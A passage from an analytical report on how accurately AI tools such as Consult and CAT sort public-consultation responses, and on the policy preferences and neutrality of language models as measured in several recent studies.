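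a + (83% − a) / 2 = (83% + a) / 2

Consult's average agreement with the two groups is between 60.5% and 69%. Consult matches neither group on 17% of responses, so it matches at least one on 83%. The groups agree with each other on 55% of responses, so Consult can match both on at most 55%, which gives the maximum average of 69%. The average is lowest if the groups also agree with each other on all of the 17% where Consult matches neither. Consult then matches both on the other 38%, which gives 60.5%.

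So Consult matched a single group between 60.5% and 69% of the time on average. That is better than 55% but far from 83%. The incubator's own figures fit this range. *Insights* reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64%–69% of responses, and these appear to be the rates for the two groups. If so, the full breakdown is:

| Who gave the same themes | Share of responses |
|---|---|
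| Consult and both groups | 50% |
| Consult and only one group | 33% |
| Both groups, but not Consult | 5% |
| Nobody | 12% |

Another way to make the comparison fair is to give people two chances as well. A third expert group that agreed with each of the other two 55% of the time would match at least one of them between 55% and 77.5% of the time, depending on how often all three agreed. Consult's 83% is still higher, but its lead is much smaller than in the headline comparison.

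The remaining lead may come from the design of the test, because the experts corrected Consult's suggestions instead of working from scratch. When two groups separately correct the same suggestions, each group's answers will usually be closer to the suggestions than to the other group's answers, because each group makes some changes that the other doesn't. The groups can agree with each other more than with Consult only if they often make the same corrections. In the water review, the two groups seem to have made the same correction for about 5% of responses, while only one group changed Consult's answer for 33%.

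The F1 scores have the same problem. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. Most of Consult's suggestions were good enough for an expert to accept, but the test can't show whether an expert working without them would have chosen the same themes.

The 22 hours of checking can't have covered every response either, since that would allow only about 1.6 seconds for each of the 50,000. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds per response, 22 hours is enough for roughly 3,400. The Independent Water Commission (2025) confirms that the evaluation used a sample. Consult did much of the sorting, but the Commission says policy experts separately read the most detailed evidence, which came in long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

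### How did CAT do when people couldn't see its answers?

The Department for Transport tested CAT in two ways. In the blind test, people and CAT analysed the same responses independently. This test covered 11 questions and about 9,100 responses. In the live pilots, officials corrected CAT's output, and the department compared the original with the corrected version. The pilots covered 32 questions and 198,000 responses for finding themes, but only 720 responses for mapping.

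| Measure | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Human-approved themes that CAT found | 75% | 90% |
| CAT's themes that matched a human-approved one | 50% | 91% |
| F1 for theme mapping | 0.75 | 0.93 |

CAT scored 0.93 when people started from its answers and 0.75 when they worked independently. Part of this gap could come from reviewers accepting suggestions they would not have made themselves. The gap doesn't isolate that effect, because the two tests used different sets of questions and the department upgraded the models during the pilots. But 0.75 is a better guide to how closely CAT matches people who work independently.

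In the blind test, CAT missed 41 of the 165 themes that people had found. Half of its own themes matched none of theirs. Some of these may have been real themes that people overlooked or thought too minor to list, and CAT may have invented others. The department couldn't tell them apart because it used another language model to decide which themes matched.

The blind mapping test also gave CAT a list of themes written by people. In real use, CAT can't map responses to a theme missing from its list, so mistakes in the first stage carry over to the second. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped build CAT, in which models both wrote the themes and mapped them. The best model scored only 0.45. Officials reviewing CAT's themes should catch many of these omissions, which is a good reason to keep that step.

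How well CAT compares with human coders also depends on who the coders are. Three trained crowd workers, recruited online, coded each response to eight of the questions, and on all eight CAT agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other. But on a question from the department's call for ideas on transport strategy, two of the department's own researchers agreed with each other more than CAT agreed with human coding (0.77 against 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance). That comparison is weak evidence because it used only 50 responses, but trained researchers are closer than crowd workers to the people CAT would replace.

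Reviewers in the pilots said CAT sometimes "read too much between the lines", attaching a related theme without enough evidence. They said it also sometimes got "the wrong end of the stick", for example by misreading whether a comment was positive or negative.

The department hoped to use the probabilities the model assigned to its yes-or-no choices to flag CAT's doubtful answers. But the probabilities were close to 100% every time, even when reviewers thought the model was wrong. CAT now gives a confidence interval for how common each theme is. The software draws 1,000 random samples from the sorted responses and measures how much the theme's share varies. The interval shows how the result might change with a different set of respondents. It doesn't account for mistakes in matching responses to themes, because every sample contains the same ones. If CAT has wrongly attached "parking" to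 200 responses, the interval will be centred on a number that is too high.

### Are the tools less accurate for some groups of people?

A model could misinterpret comments from people who write in a second language or use slang that was rare in its training text. If those people mostly belong to certain groups, the tool would report those groups' opinions less accurately, even though it is never given anyone's age or ethnicity.

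To test for this, the department used 3,612 responses to three questions from people who had given their demographic details. It calculated an F1 score for each response, then used a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several characteristics, to look for differences by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language. Together these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. CAT was about three percentage points more accurate for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents, but this difference did not appear consistently when the department analysed the questions separately or used other measures.

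The result is encouraging, but the sample left out many of the people most likely to have trouble. The respondents came from Prolific, a paid survey website, so they could all use a computer and probably wrote fairly good English. Only seven had no formal qualifications, and only 11 were 70 or older. The test also covered only mapping, so it would not have detected the problem if CAT had left a concern of older people off the list of themes.

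The disability benefits evaluation had a more realistic sample because its participants had responded to a real consultation. Consult scored an F1 of 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who didn't. Reviewers chose "none of the above" for about 4.4% of responses in both groups, so disabled people's points were no more likely to be missing from the list. The figure was 5.8% for people who preferred not to say, a difference Incubator for AI considered too small to matter in practice. The evaluation tested no other characteristic.

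### Which opinions disappear?

A tool can get a high F1 score and still miss a minority opinion completely. Suppose 2,000 people respond to a consultation, each making two points, and 60 of them mention that a new road would cut off a Traveller site. A tool maps every other point correctly but never records this one, so it is missing from the report. For those 60 responses, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. For the other 1,940, F1 is 1. The average F1 across all 2,000 responses is 0.99.

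The safeguards are also weaker for rare opinions. CAT's guidance includes a calculator that estimates how many responses officials should read. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses, it recommends starting with a random sample of 120 so that officials can be about 95% confident of seeing every theme. But if only 50 of the 5,000 people (1%) make a point, there is a 30% chance (0.99^120) that the sample will include none of them.

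CAT's golden insights are meant to capture such points. In the live pilots, officials kept most of those CAT suggested, and CAT had found 90% of the insights on the final list. But the blind test did not measure golden insights separately, so there is no good estimate of how many CAT misses when people look for them independently.

Human analysts also miss rare opinions. In very large consultations, departments sometimes analyse only a sample by hand, while CAT processes every response. A person who reads 2,000 of 100,000 responses will probably miss a point that only ten people made. CAT is more likely to find it, provided that one of the themes on its list covers it.

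The risk increases when a model writes a summary in ordinary prose. A table of themes can include a row for an opinion that 3% of people hold, but a three-paragraph summary may have to leave it out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) studied this problem using 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten public issues. Five language models turned subsets of these opinions into 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the issues, then rated a summary for that issue on how well it represented their opinion and how informative, neutral and suitable for policy decisions it was.

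The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. They used it to test 18 language models and found that the summaries consistently under-represented minority positions. The order in which a model received the opinions also affected the results. The small model's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would be perfect. The next best model the researchers compared it with reached only about 0.20. Because the small model's scores are imperfect, the general finding of under-representation is more convincing than any exact ranking of the 18 models.

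An agency could use their method to score a draft summary against each response separately and look for groups of people whose responses the summary matches poorly. An official could then read those responses and decide whether the summary should mention them. Each comparison takes about 0.03 seconds, so this is quick even for a large consultation, although the agency would first need to check how well the scoring model works in the agency's own subject area.

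Summaries of parliamentary debates have a similar problem. In *Identifying Algorithmic and Domain-Specific Bias in Parliamentary Debate Summarisation*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had language models summarize debates in the European Parliament. The summaries left out or misattributed some speakers' contributions more than others', depending partly on the speaker's party and when they spoke. The size of the bias varied with the model and the method. The most promising way to reduce it was to summarize smaller parts of the debate and then combine those summaries. This is a sensible approach for consultations too, because a response's position in the file shouldn't affect how much it counts.

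### Who decides what to count?

Even if a tool maps every response correctly, officials must still decide which responses to count together, and an F1 score doesn't measure whether their choice is fair. The water review received 50,114 responses, but only 1,605 came through the official website. About 96% came through four campaigns. The commission added campaign responses to the main results where the campaign had asked the same questions, and reported the others separately. Merging them all would have let the campaigns' priorities dominate the results, while excluding them all would have left tens of thousands of people with little influence.

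In the English pilots of PlanAI, a tool that summarizes responses to councils' local plans, some reports at first didn't distinguish between issues that many people had raised and those that only a few had mentioned, and the developers had to adjust the tool. A report that gives one person's complaint as much space as a complaint shared by 300 people is weighting views, even if unintentionally, although MHCLG describes PlanAI as giving an impartial account with no weighting of views. Greenwich also found that the tool linked some comments to the wrong policies, especially where policies overlapped. In Greater Cambridge, about 5% of respondents to a recent consultation opted out of AI summaries, so officers analysed their responses by hand.

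A large number of responses doesn't show what the whole public thinks, because people choose whether to respond. The Department for Transport therefore advises its officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of giving an exact percentage.

The number of themes also depends on human choices. When the Department for Transport tried CAT on past consultations, it found that people had sorted some of them into very broad themes, such as "Benefits (general)", where CAT listed specific benefits. In the live pilots, some officials struggled to choose between one general theme on accessible travel and a separate theme for each mode of transport. In a consultation on a new road, the same kind of choice would determine whether "noise at night" and "lorries near the school" were reported separately or combined under "traffic". If they were combined, the minister wouldn't learn that parents were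 worried about lorries, even if reviewers agreed perfectly on which responses mentioned traffic.

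## What preferences do language models show when they compare policy options?

When researchers asked language models to choose between policy options, most models gave up revenue to make pay more equal, spread a budget across many causes, and suggested amending a proposed rule instead of dropping it. "Preference" here means a consistent pattern of choices. Some of these patterns come partly from how the researchers set up the task, and two models from the same company can differ a lot.

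### Splitting a social budget

Dividing a fixed budget forces a contested trade-off, because more money for one group means less for another. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the national social budgets of Spain and Germany. They ran each model six times per country in April 2026, for 48 runs in total. In each run, they gave the model the size of the budget ($390 billion for Spain or $1.2 trillion for Germany) and a description of the country's main problems, then asked what percentage should go to each of 72 types of spending in 12 areas.

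On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the budget in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, compared with an actual share of 40–45% in Europe. They gave housing 8.7% in Spain and 8.2% in Germany, about four times its actual share of 2%, and gave employment about twice its actual share. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, where housing shortages and youth unemployment are prominent, more than they reflect government spending.

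The two sets of percentages can't be compared directly because the models also had to fund education, justice, the environment and other areas that the actual figures leave out. Those areas took about 40% of the models' money, which reduced the shares left for everything else. The table corrects for this by recalculating the shares within the five areas that appear in both sets, using the Spanish averages and the midpoint of each actual range.

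| Area | Models | Actual | Models, five areas only | Actual, five areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15% | 42.5% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 19% | 27.5% | 31% | 32% |
| Children and family | 6% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 11% | 5.5% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 9% | 2% | 15% | 2% |

After this correction, the models' shares for health and families match actual spending. Pensions still receive about half their actual share, and housing receives about six times its actual share.

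The list of spending types could explain much of the housing result, because it had seven lines for housing and five for pensions. A model that gave all 72 lines the same amount would spend 9.7% on housing and 6.9% on pensions. The four models' average for housing was slightly below 9.7%, and GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9%. So the models may have been spreading money roughly evenly across the lines more than favouring housing. If so, an official could change a tool's answer just by splitting one budget line into three.

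The prompt listed each country's problems, which may also have led to more money for housing. For Spain it mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28%, and for Germany it mentioned housing shortages in large cities. Both versions also mentioned ageing, which should have led to more money for pensions, so the prompt can't explain everything. But the researchers never ran the task without the list, so we don't know how much of the housing money was a response to it. Finding the same pattern in both countries doesn't rule out an effect of the prompt, because both versions mentioned housing.

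Current spending is a poor guide to what a government should do, though a better one to what it can do next year. Pensions take a large share because governments made promises to people who paid in for decades, and someone designing a budget from scratch could reasonably give more to the young. Spain spends about 12.6% of its GDP on pensions, or roughly $189 billion on the study's figures, and the models' average answer would cut that to about $60 billion. A tool that proposed this cut without mentioning the promises would make a serious mistake by missing the main constraint, but that isn't clear evidence of value skew. A fairer test of the models' values would give them the current budget and ask what they would change.

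The models' budgets also differed. For Spain, Claude allocated 25.6% of the budget to pensions, more than three times GPT-4o's share. Claude and DeepSeek had almost the same spending pattern across the 72 budget lines (a correlation of 0.99), even though one is American and the other Chinese. GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's budgets barely changed between the two countries, while Claude's put pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7% to 24% across identical runs, so an official who asked it only once could get a very unusual answer.

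The published significance tests probably overstate how certain these differences are. With six runs per model, the test compares 36 pairs of runs, so its statistic can't be higher than 36, but the researchers report 555 for one comparison on pensions. They seem to have counted the five pension lines in each run as separate observations, although the lines come from the same answer.

### What discount rates do the models' choices imply?

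A budget mixes many values, but *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested patience and equality separately in 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025.

To measure patience, the researchers asked each model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. They raised the larger sum in small steps and asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. They found the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. For example, if a model takes $100 now over $106 in a year but would wait for $108, its implied rate is about 7%.

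The models' discount rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the worked example from the first section, option A (150 million in year 5) and option B (300 million in year 25, to poorer households) have the same present value at a discount rate of about 3.5%. All 16 models' rates are higher than that, so without distributional weights, option A has the higher present value at every model's rate.

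Adding the Green Book's weight of 2.46 for B's poorer households moves the tie to a much higher rate:

2.46 × 300 / (1 + r)^25 = 150 / (1 + r)^5

(1 + r)^20 = 4.92, so r = 8.3%

Fourteen of the 16 rates are below 8.3% and now favour B. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Implied yearly rate | Better option without weights | Better option with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | A | B |
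| GPT-5 | 4.9% | A | B |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | A | B |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | A | B |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | A | A |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | A | A |

So the rates alone don't determine the outcome in this example. For most of these models, the decision to use weights matters more than which model the official picks.

It's also unclear whether a model would use the same discount rate for public money. The questions were about one person's $100 over at most five years, and a sensible answer depends on what that person could earn by saving it. A public discount rate depends on other things, such as expected economic growth. Fish and colleagues leave open whether the rates carry over to other settings.

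In a second experiment, the researchers told 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted, and the models then made the right choice 94–100% of the time. An official can therefore probably override a model's default by writing "use a 3% discount rate", at least in simple comparisons.

### Efficiency or equality?

To test how models trade off revenue against equal pay, Fish and colleagues had each model run an imaginary company for 30 rounds, assigning four workers to tasks of different sizes. Workers were paid more for larger tasks. The best worker earned the company 19 times as much per unit of work as the worst, so giving that worker the largest tasks raised revenue but widened the pay gap. Paying everyone equally cost about 30% of the highest possible revenue. The researchers told each model to maximize revenue and minimize differences in pay, but not how to weigh these goals.

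The researchers scored the results from 0 (as equal as possible) to 1 (as much revenue as possible). Fifteen of the 16 models scored 0.33 or lower, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.00. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 0.69.

An average score can hide very different decisions. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. A manager who gave it the same instructions twice might get nearly equal pay levels one time and a large pay gap the next.

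I wouldn't conclude from this that most models would favour poorer households in a tax reform. Pay within one company is a different issue, and the prompt told the models to reduce pay differences. A score of 0.1 also can't be converted into an elasticity for distributional weights. Fish and colleagues mainly use the scores to rank models, and their ranking of companies' models roughly matched an American survey of perceived political slant. That suggests the scores reflect more than how models treat the imaginary company, although a comparison of a handful of companies is weak evidence.

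### Can a forced choice reveal a preference?

In an earlier paper, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They reported that larger models chose more consistently, and that GPT-4o's choices implied it valued lives in some countries far more than in others, with one Japanese life worth about ten American lives.

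The main objection to forced-choice tests is that they don't let a model call two outcomes equal. Suppose a model has no preference between saving a person in one country and saving a person in another, but tends to pick whichever country the prompt describes in more familiar words. When researchers fit a scale to its answers, this habit looks like valuing lives in one country more than lives in the other. If the model could have answered "these lives matter equally", the apparent difference might have disappeared. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' apparent cultural values were unstable when the format of the questions changed.

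EconEvals also uses forced choices, but with better safeguards. Fish and colleagues reversed the options and checked that models could pursue a single goal competently before interpreting how they balanced two. They also reran the patience test on six models with 36 different names for the user. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in the implied rates, and the names had no significant effect. This is reassuring, but a bigger change than a new name, such as asking about a flood wall instead of the user's $100, might matter much more.

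Officials also rarely force a tool to choose. If someone asks whether a flood wall is worth building, a good answer could be that it depends on the discount rate. Forced choices show which way a model leans, but not how often that lean would affect ordinary policy advice.

### Commenting on proposed regulations

The US notice-and-comment process provides a more realistic test, because people with a stake in each proposed rule have already argued about it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million public comments on federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and uses some of them to build DOCKETBench, a test based on 558 sets of proposed rules and comments. The researchers gave five models the provisions of each proposed rule and asked what points commenters would make. GPT-4o mini then compared the models' answers with the points commenters actually made.

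Only 18–30% of the models' points matched something a real commenter had said. Another 55–62% were new points on topics that commenters had raised. A low match isn't always bad, since a new point could be useful to an agency. Spangher and colleagues treat the comments as a record of what people said and don't assume the commenters were right.

The kinds of points also differed. The figures below are for GPT-5 mini.

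| Type of point | GPT-5 mini | Real commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agency to modify the proposal | 86% | 44% |
| Opposes the proposal | 5% | 30% |
| Argues about procedure, such as unclear wording | 60% | 16% |
| Appeals to values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 27% |
| Draws on personal experience | 0.8% | 6% |

If an official used this model to anticipate objections to a new road charge, it might list many unclear exemptions but say very little about whether the charge is fair. It would also rarely suggest dropping the charge. The researchers summarize the task as "how should it change?", which may encourage amendments, but officials often ask similar questions when they want help with a draft.

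The models also spread their comments too evenly. They covered 78–99% of the provisions in a typical proposal, while people covered 46% and concentrated on a few. An official reading the models' comments would have trouble telling which provision was likely to cause a public fight.

### Which groups do the models agree with?

Spangher and colleagues also measured how often the models took the same side as different groups of commenters. They looked only at cases where a model and a real commenter made a point about the same thing:

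agreement = same position / (same position + opposing position)

| Model | Government | Industry | Labour unions | All commenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 59% | 38% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 60% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 68% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 44% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 55% | 46% | 53% |

Four of the five models agreed most with government commenters, and four agreed least with unions. The study's summary reports agreement as high as 68% with government and as low as 26% with unions, but these figures come from different models. GPT-5, the newest model tested, agreed with every group between 61% and 68% of the time. Given the margin of error, its agreement with unions could be anywhere from 53% to 71%, so the small gap between groups could be chance.

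Unions' positions are also unpopular with other commenters. When the researchers compared the unions' points with real comments on other rules from the same agencies, these commenters agreed with unions only 14% of the time and with other groups 23–36% of the time. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models aren't more opposed to unions than other commenters are. The comparison is weak evidence because it used only 112 pairs of points and a different model as judge, but it makes a special bias against unions less likely.

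The lower agreement still matters for policy advice because a tool that writes what a typical commenter would say could leave out a danger that only the people doing the work know about. About three quarters of the unions' points were about safety, compared with 14% of other groups' points.

The judging is another weakness, because four other models confirmed only 18–33% of a sample of the cases that GPT-4o mini had labelled as opposing. Most of the rest seemed related but not opposed. Two other judges used on the full set still found that agreement was lowest with unions, so the order of the groups is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

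One obvious remedy is to ask a model to write as a union representative, but the researchers combined the results for that persona with those for six others, including an industry representative and an ordinary citizen, so the figures don't show its effect alone. Across all seven personas, GPT-5's agreement with unions fell from 61% to 56%, GPT-5 mini's barely changed, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 26% to 44%. The personas changed which side a model took much more than what it talked about. In a separate analysis, writing as a group made a model only slightly more likely to reproduce that group's real points.

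Giving the model more information worked better. When GPT-5 received relevant facts from comments on other rules, the share of its points that matched a real one rose from 18.1% to 24.7%. An official who wants to know what unions think should give the tool some union submissions, or read them directly, instead of asking it to imagine what a union would say.

### What people want or what is good for them

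Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as constituents wish, and a trustee, who votes for what seems best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku in both roles. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional American voters. The models then predicted how each voter would vote on a policy when acting as delegates, and estimated how well off the voter would be after a yes or a no vote when acting as trustees.

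In one version of the trustee test, the models gave scores from 0 to 100 for six five-year periods, and the researchers added them up:

total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee then chose the vote with the higher total. α sets how much future benefits are discounted. When α is 1, a benefit in 25 years counts as much as one today. Britain's current 3% discount rate would make α about 0.86 (1 / 1.03^5).

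The researchers also asked each model for its own position, without any voter in mind. On contested issues, GPT-4o's own position matched 63% of its delegate votes and 83% of the trustee votes in which it gave most weight to the long term. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 57% and 72%. Averaged across the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

The change was largest for voters whose predicted views were furthest from the model's. Among Republicans, agreement with the model's position on contested issues rose from 19% to 62%, while among Democrats it fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

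The instruction to act as a trustee also had the benefit of generally bringing votes closer to the experts' view on topics where experts mostly agree, such as vaccines and carbon emissions. The problem is that it also moves votes on questions that expertise can't settle.

The shift didn't happen every time. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet's trustee votes matched its own position less often than its delegate votes did. GPT-4o also invented the voters, so nobody could check whether the predictions were right or whether the trustee votes would have served real people's interests. But Fulay and colleagues do show that a small change in the question can make a large difference to how a model votes. "What do residents want from this road?" and "What would be best for residents in the long run?" both sound neutral, but the second leaves more room for the model's own position.

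### Can models write good recommendations?

Officials usually want written advice rather than a percentage or a vote. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), Ke, Zhou and Zhao removed the policy recommendations from ten research papers on Chinese social security. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote new ones, and three experts ranked them against the originals without knowing the source of each. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations ranked first for nine of the ten papers, and GPT-4o's ranked last for nine.

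The comparison wasn't quite fair to the human researchers, because the experts compared shortened human advice with complete AI advice. The human researchers had written paragraphs, which Ke and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to condense into bullet points that looked like the models' output. Other people checked that the meaning was the same. Ke and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's Chinese training helped it, but it could also have helped that DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and GPT-4o isn't. With only two models, the study can't separate these explanations.

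DeepSeek's advice was more detailed, and some of the details contained value judgments. For delivery workers, it proposed giving people with good contribution records priority for school places and public housing, which would make a child's school place depend partly on a parent's payments. It also proposed refunding 20% of health insurance premiums to people aged 25–35 who had made no claims for three years, which would return money to healthy people that could otherwise help pay for the sick. DeepSeek presented both as incentives and wrote that its plan would face little social resistance. The experts ranked its recommendations for this paper first. A minister could accept such a plan because it is thorough, without noticing the assumptions about fairness in it.

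A model can also come up with reasons for a policy. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Lucau and Voicu gave six models 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the most likely official justification for each. They ran each model five times per proposal and had another model score the 450 resulting texts from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real justification. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.

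The models did best on routine proposals, such as those that put EU directives into national law. They did worse when the reasons for a proposal were specific to Romanian politics, as with one to reserve money for a particular religious institution. In those cases, they often wrote a plausible justification that had little to do with the real one. Claude Haiku tended to make the right kinds of argument but support them with wrong details, including made-up article numbers.

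Lucau and Voicu argue that ignorance of local context is a bigger danger to legislators than a stable ideological lean. They show that this ignorance is a problem, but they didn't measure ideological lean, so they can't say which is bigger. A high score means only that a model argued like the proposal's sponsors, which is useful for drafting a justification, but a legislator deciding how to vote also needs the case against the proposal. Longer answers may also have scored higher because of their length, since the better-scoring models wrote roughly twice as much.

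Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, instead compared models' answers with those of local experts on homelessness. The models chose between homelessness policies for South Bend, Barcelona, Johannesburg and Macau, and the researchers also simulated the effects of the recommended policies. They see promise in using models to suggest alternatives, provided that local experts help adapt them to each place. I think expert judgment is a better standard than current spending or an official justification, since local experts can recognize a policy that would fail in their city. But experts' choices also depend on their values. If a model agrees with them that a city should provide permanent housing before more emergency shelters, its answer may only reflect the same view of whose needs come first.

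### Do the findings apply to 2026 models?

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. The budget study took place that year but used models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models in EconEvals came out in November 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the main findings on the models that agencies are starting to buy.

Results for older models are a poor guide to newer ones because preferences can change quickly between versions. The implied discount rate rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the efficiency score rose from 0.23 to 0.69. Claude's discount rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. If a supplier makes a similar model upgrade in an advisory tool, an official who repeats last month's question could get advice that gives much more or much less weight to the future.

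## Can a model be neutral on a contested trade-off, and how is that tested?

If an agency worried about value skew asks its supplier for a neutral tool, the request is ambiguous. "Neutral" can mean several things, and a tool that is neutral in one sense often isn't in another.

A hypothetical city is considering charging drivers to enter its centre. Cleaner air would be worth £50 million a year to households on the median income. Drivers would lose £40 million a year, even after counting what the city does with the revenue. Of that loss, £30 million would fall on households with half the median income and £10 million on households at the median. Polls show that 60% of residents oppose the charge, while 80% of transport economists support it. An official asks an advisory tool whether the city should go ahead.

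| Meaning of "neutral" | What the tool would write |
|---|---|
| Declining to recommend | A list of effects, with no advice |
| Giving each side equal space | Two paragraphs for the charge and two against |
| Reflecting public support | Mostly the case against |
| Reflecting expert support | Mostly the case for |
| Following the user's values | For the charge if the official puts clean air first, against it if the official puts poorer drivers first |
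| Disclosing the values used | "Go ahead", with a note that the analysis counts every pound equally |

Until a city council acts on a proposed congestion charge, people keep driving in for free and residents keep breathing the exhaust, so a model that declines to make a recommendation is making a less safe choice than it seems. Giving supporters and opponents equal space makes economists look evenly divided, even if they aren't. It also leaves out anyone who wants a third option, such as a charge with a discount for low-income drivers.

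Presenting policy views according to how much support they have requires deciding whose support counts. Economists probably know more than most residents about whether a congestion charge would reduce traffic, but that doesn't make them better judges of whether it is fair.

If the tool follows the user's values, two officials who ask the same question can get opposite advice. Disclosing the assumptions behind the advice shows the council which one to question, but doesn't make the advice impartial. A tool can combine disclosure with most of the other approaches, but it still has to either make a recommendation or decline to.

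### Is full neutrality possible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. It argues that no AI system can fully achieve this, because the political spectrum has no neutral point (moderates hold a position too), doing nothing helps whichever side is already stronger, and even a commitment to neutrality depends on values such as tolerance. It adds that neutrality would be hard to confirm, since nobody can fully know a system's consequences or its makers' intentions.

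Neutrality is also difficult for technical reasons. Training data and human raters introduce their own leanings. Because models choose words partly at random, a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular official a slanted answer.

The argument about tolerance is the weaker one, because people on both sides of the road charge dispute can value tolerance, so a tool that depends on it hasn't taken a side. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection, that people who accept values like tolerance may be able to achieve a narrower neutrality, in which nobody justifies a policy by claiming that one way of life is best. The argument about doing nothing is harder to answer in policy advice, because keeping things as they are is always one of the options.

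Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer:

- Refusal: the model doesn't answer.
- Avoidance: it gives related facts without answering the question.
- Reasonable pluralism: it presents all reasonable views.
- Output transparency: it labels the slant in its answer.

Three apply to a whole system:

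- Uniform neutrality: everyone gets the same answer.
- Reflective neutrality: the system matches each user's own leaning.
- System transparency: the developer publishes the system's known leanings.

The eighth, neutrality through diversity, depends on people being able to choose among many systems with different leanings, so it won't help a government whose departments all use the same model.

Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control. Avoidance can introduce its own slant. If someone asks what share of a budget schools should get and the model replies that they now get 30%, the reply may sound like an endorsement of 30%.

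The researchers also tested how often models used the four single-answer techniques. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. These are older models, and GPT-4o labelled the answers, with only a small human check.

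### Pluralistic alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to act on human intentions and values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that the usual post-training fits a model to average preferences and treats disagreement between people as noise. They define three kinds of model that would preserve the disagreement:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
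- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user specifies.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

In the road charge example, a model that matched the city's residents would oppose the charge in 60% of its answers and support it in 40%. Such a model could be useful for testing a survey, but an official who asked it only once would get advice that depended on chance.

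Post-training also seems to make models worse at matching a population's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of models' and people's answers to survey questions, where 0 means the distributions are identical. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after. It also rose for the other four models they tested on those questions. An official who wants to know what residents think should use a poll.

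Each kind of pluralism still requires someone to make a value judgment. For an Overton-pluralistic model, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many gives weak arguments undeserved credibility. Steering a model towards a broadly defined group risks reducing that group to a stereotype. Matching a model's answers to a population's views requires choosing the population, and the city's residents may disagree with commuters from outside who would also pay the charge.

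Sorensen and colleagues also propose combining the ratings of a jury, a group of people whose preferences the developers model separately. If the jurors' ratings of an option are u₁ to uₙ, its overall score is:

w = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

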